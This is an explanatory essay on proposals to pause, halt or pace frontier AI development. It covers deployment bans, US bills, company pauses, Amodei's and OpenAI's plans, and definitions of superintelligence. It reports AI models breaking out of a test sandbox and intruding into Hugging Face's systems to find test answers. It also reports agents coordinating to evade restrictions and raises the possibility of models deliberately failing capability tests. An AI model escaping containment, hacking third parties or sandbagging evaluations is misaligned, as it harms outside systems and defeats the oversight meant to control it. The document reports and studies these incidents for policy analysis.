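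A blanket ban on building data centres doesn't distinguish between types of chip, which is awkward if the ban is meant as a first step towards Krueger's hardwired pause. Companies could still fill their existing data centres with training-capable hardware, but couldn't build a new one for inference-only chips. Such a ban would need an exemption for inference-only data centres, and inspectors to make sure that companies put no other chips in them.

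## Halting the deployment of new models

A halt on deployment applies once a developer has trained a model and wants to let people use it. The rule has to specify who may use the model and on what conditions. Even if the rule lets no one use the model, the developer keeps the parameters. The 2023 open letter proposed roughly the reverse, since it would have stopped training but allowed the release of anything already trained.

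### The complaint against GPT-4

The earliest request of this kind came on 30 March 2023, in the same week as the open letter. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a nonprofit in Washington, filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. In the complaint, *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023), CAIDP asked the commission to "halt further commercial deployment of GPT by OpenAI" and to require an independent assessment of GPT products before any future deployment.

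US law forbids unfair practices, meaning those likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. CAIDP quoted OpenAI's own documents on harmful stereotypes, disinformation and cybersecurity, and argued that the company had released GPT-4 fully aware of these risks. This legal argument doesn't depend on any view about superintelligence.

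The complaint defines "GPT" as a family of language models, so its main request would cover GPT-4's successors too. But the request in its opening summary is only to end "further commercial releases of GPT-4". It is also unclear whether "further" would have let OpenAI keep serving its existing customers or required it to cut them off. OpenAI's own staff could have kept using the model, and Google could still have released any model.

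CAIDP's press release says the suspension should last until OpenAI complies with the FTC's guidance on AI products. Under that guidance, companies should, for example, be transparent and test for discrimination. OpenAI might have complied within months without making GPT-4 any less capable.

CMSWire pointed out at the time that the complaint was only a request and that nothing was stopping OpenAI from releasing new models. CAIDP did not get the halt it asked for, and OpenAI went on to release GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-5.

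### PauseAI's approval before deployment

The international agency that PauseAI proposes would approve deployments as well as training runs. The October 2024 version of the proposal would allow deployment only once "no dangerous capabilities are present". Independent experts would check this by red-teaming the model, which means deliberately trying to make it behave harmfully. The list of dangerous capabilities could change as AI improves.

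It is unclear whether the agency would judge the model or the product built on it. In June 2026 Anthropic widely released Fable, which SecurityWeek describes as a limited version of the more advanced Mythos. Anthropic had tightly restricted access to Mythos because of cybersecurity fears. An agency that judged a model's underlying abilities would presumably reject Mythos even for a few vetted firms that wanted it to repair their own software. If the agency judged only what users can get out of the product, it might approve Fable and then have to reconsider when someone found a jailbreak, a way around the restrictions.

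PauseAI warns that "fully relying on model evaluations is not enough". Testers can prove that a model has an ability by getting it to use that ability once, but if they fail, they may just have asked the wrong way. Users can also give a model more inference, new tools or extra training after it has passed. PauseAI therefore wants limits on training too, and a government that adopted only its deployment rule would be relying fully on evaluations.

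### The hunger strikers' conditional demand

In September 2025 two activists asked companies to halt voluntarily if their rivals did the same. Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. Days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, began another outside Google DeepMind in London (The San Francisco Standard, 2025).

Trazzi has stated his demand in two ways. *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind* (Remmelt, 2025) reproduces a statement in which he asks DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to promise to "halt the development of frontier AI models" if all the other major companies agree to do the same. In Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025), Trazzi says his "only ask" is a promise not to "release any more frontier models" if the other labs stop too. The second promise would let DeepMind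 keep training better models and using them in-house.

The condition differs as well. Companies that each promise to halt once the others *agree* can all stop at the same moment, but if each promises to halt once the others have *stopped*, they can all wait indefinitely without breaking their word. A later open letter, which Dazed quotes, extends the condition to major companies "in the West and China". Trazzi told the magazine that many people wrongly thought he wanted development to stop the next day, when he saw the promise as a first step towards coordinating a halt.

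Neither company immediately responded to Business Insider. Pulse's *AI Safety Activists Launch Hunger Strike at Google DeepMind* reports that Trazzi had to stop on medical advice, and describes another striker, Denys Sheremet, as leading the protest. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new frontier models in 2026, so rivals have not met the condition since, and Hassabis could have made the promise without holding back any models.

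### Bills that tie release to a government test

US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. It covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, a hundred times MIRI's cap. Their developers would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and parameters on request. Anyone who deployed such a system without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

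Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that developers could not release a model to consumers until it met the bill's "required safety criteria". The bill contains no such criteria. The department would test the model and give the developer a report on its risks, but a developer that cooperated fully could then release the model even if it did badly on every test. The bill also doesn't specify that testing must finish before release, though the department might argue that a company that releases a model halfway through testing isn't really taking part.

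The bill could still lead to a stricter system. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licences and certification. Congress could then make release depend on the results.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that its sponsors pressed for a vote in September 2026, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November election, and President Trump dismissed the urgency. Democrats then won both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* on 1 December that it was still unclear what form AI legislation would take. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January,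 its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, from July 2026, is weaker because it would in effect only delay a release by three weeks, however dangerous the model turned out to be. According to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model at least 21 days before releasing it. The NSA could offer guidance but could not block the release, and the developer would not have to wait for the tests to finish. The law firm thought the bill was unlikely to pass in its current form before the end of the session.

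The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in June 2026 by the Republican Jay Obernolte, would normally let developers decide whether to deploy a model. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a Democrat who champions the bill with him, the developer would publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks before or when deploying it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that companies would decide for themselves whether releasing a high-risk model is acceptable. In an emergency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The bill had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November.

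Senate negotiators have also discussed a power to block the release of unsafe models, which would involve the federal courts, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Anthropic has privately circulated a similar draft. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, citing Politico, reports that the government could block a model only if the model posed an imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, and that officials would also have to persuade a federal judge.

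| Proposal | What the developer must do | Could a bad test result block release? | Use by the developer's own staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIDP's complaint | Pass an independent assessment and follow FTC guidance | Probably | Continues |
| PauseAI | Get the international agency's approval | Yes | Unclear |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Take part in federal testing | No | Continues |
| Warner | Give the NSA 21 days' access | No | Probably continues |
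| FRONTIER Act | Publish a report on the model | Only through an emergency order | Continues unless an emergency order stops it |
| Anthropic's draft | Publish a report on the model | Only through a judge | Unclear |

### Where deployment begins

The Hawley and Blumenthal bill has the most precise definition of deployment, which is to release a system, sell it or otherwise provide access to it "outside the custody of the developer". Under this definition, a company could let thousands of its own engineers use a new model every day without deploying it.

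Some campaigners want to close that gap. In a coalition letter of 16 September 2026, published by ARI (2026), they ask the Senate for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". A rule on internal deployment would need its own definition of when deployment starts, because a model already runs inside the company during reinforcement learning and testing. The rule could use the day staff start using the model for ordinary work, but an outsider would find that date hard to check.

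Limited previews are easier to classify under the bill, since giving even one customer access counts as deployment. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos would count. Under a literal reading, so would lending a model to an outside laboratory for safety tests, although the bill's deployment ban covers only systems "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", which might exempt such tests. A clear exemption for testers would need to limit their number, or a company could avoid the ban by classifying large numbers of paying customers as testers.

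The bill explicitly includes open-weight releases. For these releases, the timing of the test matters more than the size of the fine, because no penalty can retrieve copies people have already downloaded. Evaluators would also have to consider what a model could do after others had fine-tuned it.

Updates to a model already on sale are the hardest case. The FRONTIER Act's reporting duty applies to a "new or substantially modified" model. If a regulator borrowed the European limit of a third of the original compute, a company could make four updates of 10 per cent each, 40 per cent in total, without any single update reaching the limit. One small update can also matter a great deal, as o1's reasoning training showed, and adding plugins doesn't change the parameters.

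### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government has already used export controls to halt deployment once. On 12 June 2026, days after Fable 5's wide release, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, perhaps because it had no quick way to check everyone's nationality.

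The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. It therefore restricted use within the company more than the Hawley and Blumenthal bill would, although an American engineer could keep using a model that a Canadian colleague could not. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

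These events suggest that a government can stop the use of a hosted model within hours, without chip inspectors or a treaty. The standard it applied was much less satisfactory. Anthropic complained that the government had acted on "a narrow potential jailbreak" and that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments" (Fortune, 2026). The company had a commercial interest in saying so, but the same problem would arise under PauseAI's rule if testers can find some jailbreak in nearly every model. Anthropic also said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

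### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was a more capable, unreleased research system. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills in a closed environment when they found a previously unknown vulnerability that let them reach the internet. They then used stolen credentials and further exploits to get into Hugging Face's production systems. By OpenAI's account at the time, the models were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

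OpenAI called the unreleased system "an internal-only research prototype" that was "never intended for public release", so a halt on releases would not have applied to it. Nobody outside OpenAI had access to the prototype, so under the Hawley and Blumenthal definition the company never deployed it, even though it was operating inside somebody else's computers. Warner's 21 days would never have started, because OpenAI had no plan to put the prototype on the market. Blocking the release of GPT-5.6 Sol would not have helped much, since OpenAI could still have run the same test on that model.

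The FRONTIER Act's emergency power covers internal use, but the commerce secretary would have had to learn about the danger beforehand. OpenAI itself didn't connect the intrusion with its models until days after Hugging Face had contained it.

The breach also happened during an evaluation, and most deployment rules would require more evaluations. To find out whether a model can hack, testers have to let it try, so a law that requires such tests should also specify how to contain the model during them. The Hawley and Blumenthal programme would develop "recommended containment protocols", but developers would not have to follow them.

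### The case for stopping only releases

A large advantage of a deployment halt over the training caps is that the regulator judges a model that already exists. Nobody has to forecast a score or guess how capable a model trained with 10^24 FLOP will be next year. If better methods produce a dangerous model from a small training run, a capability test can still catch it, provided the developer submits the model. Research can also continue, including safety research on models more capable than any on the market, which PauseAI's critics say is necessary.

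Halting deployment is also easier to enforce than halting training, because a company can hide a training run but can't secretly sell a product to millions of people. And if new models earn nothing until they pass, developers have a reason to make them safer and somewhat less money for training the next ones.

These advantages are real if the danger comes mainly from customers, such as criminals who want help with cyberattacks or fraud, but much weaker if it comes from the model itself or the company that owns it. A spy or a dishonest employee can still steal the parameters of an unreleased model. The developer can also use the model to design a better one, unless another rule restricts this, such as a proposed waiting period before a model may help build its successor.

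Competition would continue too. Nolan reports that experts think no company can credibly slow down alone, because it would lose ground to less cautious rivals. A release halt that binds every company would remove the pressure to launch first, but not the pressure to have the best model ready when the halt ends. Every company could keep training, and their unreleased models might become several generations more advanced than anything the public has seen, which would make it harder for legislators to judge when to lift the halt.

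## Slowdown plans from AI companies and what their own pauses stopped

Some people inside the frontier companies want to slow this competition without halting it. They call this "pacing", after *Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter that employees of those companies published in July 2026. The letter calls only for the ability to pace development, so a company could support it and keep training at full speed, as long as it helped build the means of slowing down later.

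Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further two months later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, but that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

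Amodei had changed his mind because AI systems had begun to speed up the work of building their successors and because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step. He thinks some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Neither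 of them had specified a pace at that point.

### The rules in Amodei's outline

Amodei gave more detail on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a US law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. As the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) points out in *AI*, the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Unlike PauseAI's treaty, it would not restrict small university models.

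A frontier company would have to assess a new model's risks each time it started training the model or using it internally, and it would have to disclose serious incidents. The assessment comes much earlier than the report in the FRONTIER Act, but this rule alone wouldn't stop a company from training or using a model it had assessed as dangerous.

Under Amodei's plan, government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could then block a model's release, internal use or training if it saw "an unacceptable risk to the public". Amodei wants officials to follow a set procedure so that they can't decide arbitrarily or in secret.

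This power could have applied to OpenAI's research prototype before the Hugging Face breach, while a rule on releases could not. But "unacceptable" is hard to define, because a test can show that a model can write malicious code but not how much risk the public should accept. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, comments on the outline in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He expects disputes over such decisions to be unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but he would still rather have the government decide than the companies.

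Anthropic has sometimes asked for less. In June, The Decoder reported, Amodei wanted an agency like the aviation authorities that inspect aircraft, with the power to block or withdraw dangerous models. But the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October required an imminent danger and a federal judge's consent. Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with much of the November essay, but he points out that the October draft is the only federal bill Anthropic has backed, and he predicts that the company will keep opposing strong laws (Common Dreams, 2026).

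Embedded evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, as supervisors do in some banks. They would check whether the company's safety practices were adequate and whether staff followed them. Amodei would have them verify and report, so the company or the government would still decide whether to stop.

The law could also limit progress directly. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes two options Amodei considers. One would limit the computing power a company uses to make models more capable. The other, which he prefers, would bar companies from training or deploying models above capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. An agency would set the thresholds.

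The second option resembles PauseAI's treaty, but PauseAI requires a guarantee of safety and Amodei asks only for "corresponding improvements". If a new model were twice as good at finding software vulnerabilities, the agency would have to decide how much better the model's safeguards should be. Depending on how strict the agency was, this requirement could amount to a halt or might never block anything.

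Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, also of the AI Futures Project, think judging models case by case is a mistake because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be. Common Dreams reports that they fear companies would continue dangerous work with a "stamp of approval". Lifland prefers to limit the computing power used for AI research. Such a limit could cover inference by AI systems that do research, which the treaty drafts leave out. But the same chips can both answer customers' questions and run experiments, so inspectors would need to see what each job was for.

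*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that states should be free to go further than the federal law "in most areas". A state could therefore probably still enact its own halt.

### What starts the waiting period

The most novel rule in the outline is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei points out that AI companies have used models for years to do routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. He wants to allow that but prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. He proposes a waiting period during which a significantly more capable model may not help improve future frontier models. The period would last 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it substantially.

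The sentence that proposes the legal wait does not specify when it would begin. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Under the terms quoted in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the company will not use a model for capability research in the first 14 days "after training" it. The legal wait would presumably start at the same point.

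Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March and has to wait 90 days. It could sell the model in March if the tests went well. Its researchers could use the model for safety work, which has a narrow exemption, and keep using the previous model to improve capabilities. They could start training the successor on 2 March, provided they didn't use the new model to do it. From 30 May they could use the new model for capabilities work too.

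The end of training can also be unclear. A developer may finish pre-training in January and continue reinforcement learning until March. The model can already write code by January, but a waiting period that starts in March wouldn't cover its use before then. If the waiting period started when pre-training ended, it could expire before the final model existed. The law could avoid both problems by forbidding capability research with any version of the model until 90 days after the final version is finished.

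A company could also exploit the phrase "significantly greater capabilities" by improving its model a little every month and arguing that no single version was significantly better than the last. Or it could save the new model's answers to customers during the wait and train the successor on them afterwards. Whether that counts as using the model to improve a future one would depend on the final wording.

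The exemption for safety work is the hardest part to enforce. If a new model finds a flaw in the training process, and fixing it makes the next model both more honest and better at mathematics, the work is both safety and capability research. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* criticizes Anthropic for deciding for itself which work counts as safety research. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could decide.

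Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, finds the 14 days absurdly short. He assumes that six more generations of models would bring Anthropic to the point where it could no longer stop its AI, and that no progress happens during the waits. The waits would then delay that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days. On the same assumptions, waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 360 to 540 days.

Lifland's estimates are much lower. He estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait starting in January 2027 would delay AI that can do all AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. He calls these estimates highly uncertain, and they assume that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model, which he describes as generous. He supports the idea but wants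 a longer wait.

Both calculations suggest that even the legal version would delay dangerous AI by only months, or perhaps a year. Amodei compares the wait to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. Even a short delay in each cycle could be useful, because it prevents a new model from starting work on its successor the day it is finished.

### OpenAI's limit relative to people

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Companies would also have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

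OpenAI's limit relative to people would still allow superintelligence. AI could exceed humans by some margin, which would widen as confidence in safety techniques increases. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They leave it to society to decide how large the margin should be.

The statement doesn't specify which people to compare the AI with. A model could be far better than an average adult at mathematics but no better than the best mathematician, and a large research institute might outperform either. The margin is also supposed to grow "as human capabilities grow". If better AI makes scientists more productive, a company could argue that human capabilities have grown and that the limit on AI should therefore rise.

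The thresholds are closer to an operational rule because OpenAI proposes a way to measure them. It would use perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ", together with other evaluations. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss, a model's prediction error:

perplexity = e^L

Here L is the average loss per token, using natural logarithms. A perplexity of 1 would mean perfect prediction, so a more capable model has a lower perplexity.

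A loss threshold has a practical advantage over a test such as MMLU. A developer can measure the loss throughout pre-training and stop when the model reaches the threshold. The developer could often also forecast the loss of a planned run, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, to see whether it would cross the threshold.

Perplexity is harder to compare between companies because their software may split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 2,000. One company's software splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, so the average loss is 2 and the perplexity is about 7.4. The other's splits it into 800 longer tokens, so the average is 2.5 and the perplexity is about 12.2. The second model looks much weaker although it is just as good. A regulator could correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters,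 but it would also need every company to use the same text.

OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report based on TechCrunch. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that values are hard to compare between laboratories and that perplexity doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stop just short of a threshold and use reasoning training to make the model much more capable. Compute caps have the same problem with o1.

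At the first threshold, OpenAI would require "monitorability", meaning roughly that people can see and understand what a model is doing. It chose this because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. If researchers couldn't solve that problem, a strict version of the rule would stop further progress, at least for the most capable models. But "progress" might mean training, internal use or release, and a company could read it as only release.

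The statement does not yet require anyone to stop anything, because it contains no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman, in an accompanying post, called it a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. Amodei at least gives the government a role, and lawmakers could enact some of his rules without first defining human intelligence.

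### What the companies' own pauses covered

Both companies point to pauses of their own. The table also includes Anthropic's earlier decision to hold back Mythos.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos | General release | Restricted access | February to June 2026 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Safety and security work | Not given in OpenAI's November statement |
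| Anthropic, pre-training delay | Pre-training of its next model | Smaller-scale research | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Anthropic, release pause | General release of new frontier models | Service of released models | Until its misuse classifiers improve |
| Anthropic, waiting period | Capability research with a new model | Safety research with that model, all research with older ones | 14 days per model |

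OpenAI's pause covered training and also evaluation, which most treaty drafts would allow. It applied only to the "most capable" models, and Altman and Brockman don't specify which models those were. They say the pause had "a real competitive cost".

InfoCom links OpenAI's pause to a series of safety incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot service during a training task. Amodei says no incident or suspected incident caused Anthropic's delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* quotes him saying Anthropic acted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

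Anthropic delayed the start of a single training run. During the delay, the company moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to safety and security, with more than 100 others to follow, and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research continued and will make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, after deciding to postpone the next model's pre-training.

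Anthropic separately paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Parekh adds that the pause will last until the company has better misuse classifiers, which are programs that detect harmful requests. A pause on general release could still allow a restricted release to selected customers, like that of Mythos. Anthropic has also delayed the "full" internal deployment of one model, which suggests that some staff may already use it.

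Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, WPXI reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Lifland estimates that the delay will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his model understates the effect slightly. Both can be right, because a company can lose much of its lead over a rival in six weeks without much change in when somebody builds a dangerous model, especially if research continues and the rival doesn't slow down.

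Outsiders can check little of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pre-training begin in January. But in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it had delayed pre-training a new model by "more than a month". A false statement there could bring legal trouble, so the delay was probably real, though a prospectus can't show whether the company used the time well.

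METR has shown that closer inspection is possible. Its researchers reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff from 12 August to 29 October. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). About 80 per cent of the speed-up probably came from the company's own use of AI. Evaluators with this access could check the start of a training run or review records of what a new model did in its first 14 days. But the company would still decide what they could publish, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

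Anthropic also decides for itself when each of its measures ends. Amodei says the company will extend the pre-training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, but Anthropic sets the standard for that progress. These commitments are at least easier to fulfil than its pledge in June. According to Tech Trenches, that pledge applied only if every rival slowed down too, a condition with the same weakness as the hunger strikers' demand.

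### Critics and Amodei's reply

Campaigners object that these plans would let the dangerous work continue. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, says that nothing Amodei proposes "would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating from where it is today". Casar, whose bill with Sanders would pause advanced AI development, responded that laws were better than blog posts. Häggström thinks a company that may be on track to destroy the world should stop whether or not its rivals do.

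The criticism is accurate about the voluntary measures. Anthropic kept researching better models throughout the delay, and its staff can use each new model for that research after two weeks. The criticism is less fair to the proposed law, which would allow a government to block training altogether. Whether a government did so would depend on thresholds that nobody has set.

Amodei replies that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and that the technology will bring great benefits. He also believes it is possible to build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He doesn't say in that reply what evidence would persuade the company.

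In his September essay, he had also written that the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense to him. He saw no good use for the extra time, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous AI from them. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument for more time, but it supports a pause as much as a slowdown, because researchers could keep studying today's models while nobody trained new ones.

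His case against a pause therefore depends mostly on China and on the benefits that a pause would postpone. He estimates that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The year or two he hopes to gain would use up that lead unless China also slowed down. He wants to keep the lead by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, protecting models from theft and preventing unauthorised distillation.

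Lifland thinks researchers need many years to learn to align superintelligence, far longer than any American lead would last, so he considers an agreement with China probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China still seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing the race.

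## Bans on superintelligence and the conditions that start or end a halt

Some proposals would forbid anyone from creating superintelligence by any method, instead of imposing waiting periods or compute limits on companies. Such a ban doesn't become outdated when someone finds a way to train models with less compute, and it lets companies build anything weaker. But officials have to be able to recognise superintelligence, preferably before anyone has built it.

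### Three definitions of superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 open letter, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", and its signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Its introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Such an AI would have to beat the best mathematicians at mathematics and the best negotiators at negotiating. A system that could break into any computer in the world but was bad at most other work would not count as superintelligence. A draft bill from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), later quoted the statement's call for a prohibition.

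Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary of their plans dated 3 September 2026, included AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in "a broad range of domains or tasks". If "human" means an average adult, that might have covered GPT-4, given its bar exam result. The release of 23 September, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead describes AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". This wording no longer includes AI that only matches human performance, but it still doesn't specify which humans AI is compared with.

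The bill bans a system that meets either of two tests. The second covers AI with "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government". Overthrowing a government is a much lower bar than destroying or disempowering humanity, since people have overthrown many governments without superhuman intelligence. The first summary set the bar even lower by including "undermining" the US government, which a very persuasive propaganda system might do.

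The U.S. Senate bill by Hawley and Blumenthal, introduced a year earlier, has a definition that is harder to meet. It defines superintelligence as AI that has, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", all the characteristics on a list. Sanders and Casar borrowed the phrase about easy modification for their first summary. This wording is useful because a developer could otherwise stop just short of the definition and let a customer make the remaining changes. But "easily" could mean an afternoon of fine-tuning or several months of reinforcement learning.

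MIRI's treaty draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defines superintelligence only by its danger, as any AI with cognitive performance so far above the human level that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The draft calls this an operational definition, but an outsider could hardly use it to decide whether a particular model is forbidden.

The table applies the definitions to some hypothetical systems.

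| System | *Statement on Superintelligence* | Sanders and Casar, 23 September | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as an average adult at nearly everything | No | No | No |
| Better than every expert at nearly everything, but unable to defeat humanity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Able to seize the US government, but not to destroy humanity | Only if it also outperforms everyone at nearly everything | Yes | No |
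| Able to make and release a virus that kills everyone, but poor at other work | No | Yes | Probably |

President Trump told the UN on 22 September that US government documents would from now on use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A statute can define its own terms, so this would not change what the Sanders-Casar bill forbids. But it could easily confuse voters who hear that Congress wants to ban superintelligence, because in Trump's usage the word would cover all AI, including spam filters.

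### Recognising it in time

Nobody can reliably tell before training whether a model will meet any of these definitions. Forecasting a model's loss doesn't help, because no known loss value marks the point at which a model can overthrow a government.

Testing a finished model helps compare it to humans. Examiners could give the model and some experts the same tasks in, say, fifty fields. They would have to agree on the fields and on how much inference the model may use, but these are ordinary problems of test design.

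The tests for destructive ability are much harder to design, because the only conclusive test of whether an AI can destroy humanity is too dangerous to run. Examiners would have to use substitutes, such as simulated cyberattacks. As in other evaluations, a model's failure would prove little, because a model that could plan humanity's destruction might also work out that it should fail the test.

It is also unclear what counts as one system. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, justifies the bill partly by the July breach at OpenAI, in which over 1,000 agents got onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to evade their restrictions. Suppose each agent in such a group is no better than a good programmer, but a million of them together could overthrow a government. If "system"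 means the model, the developer has built nothing illegal. If it means the group, the same model becomes illegal once somebody runs enough copies, and the developer could not have found this out by testing one copy.

The bill's criminal penalties make this uncertainty more serious. According to The Standard, under the House version people who recklessly breach certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and others could be banned from the AI industry for ten. Recklessness usually means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about. That suits a ban on a result fairly well, because an engineer who was surprised by a model's abilities would have a defence, while one who ignored alarming test results would not. It works less well when experts disagree about the risk. A prosecutor might argue that it was reckless to take a 5 per cent chance of creating superintelligence, while the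 engineer's colleagues might put the chance at zero.

Sanders and Casar would have a new federal department "supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence", so they evidently think someone might break the ban. If the system met MIRI's definition of superintelligence, the department might be too late to destroy it.

### MIRI's presumption about intent

Article I of MIRI's draft forbids countries to develop or "seek to" develop superintelligence. Taken alone, the ban on seeking to develop it would require inspectors to prove what a developer intended. A company could say, perhaps truthfully, that it only wanted a better chatbot.

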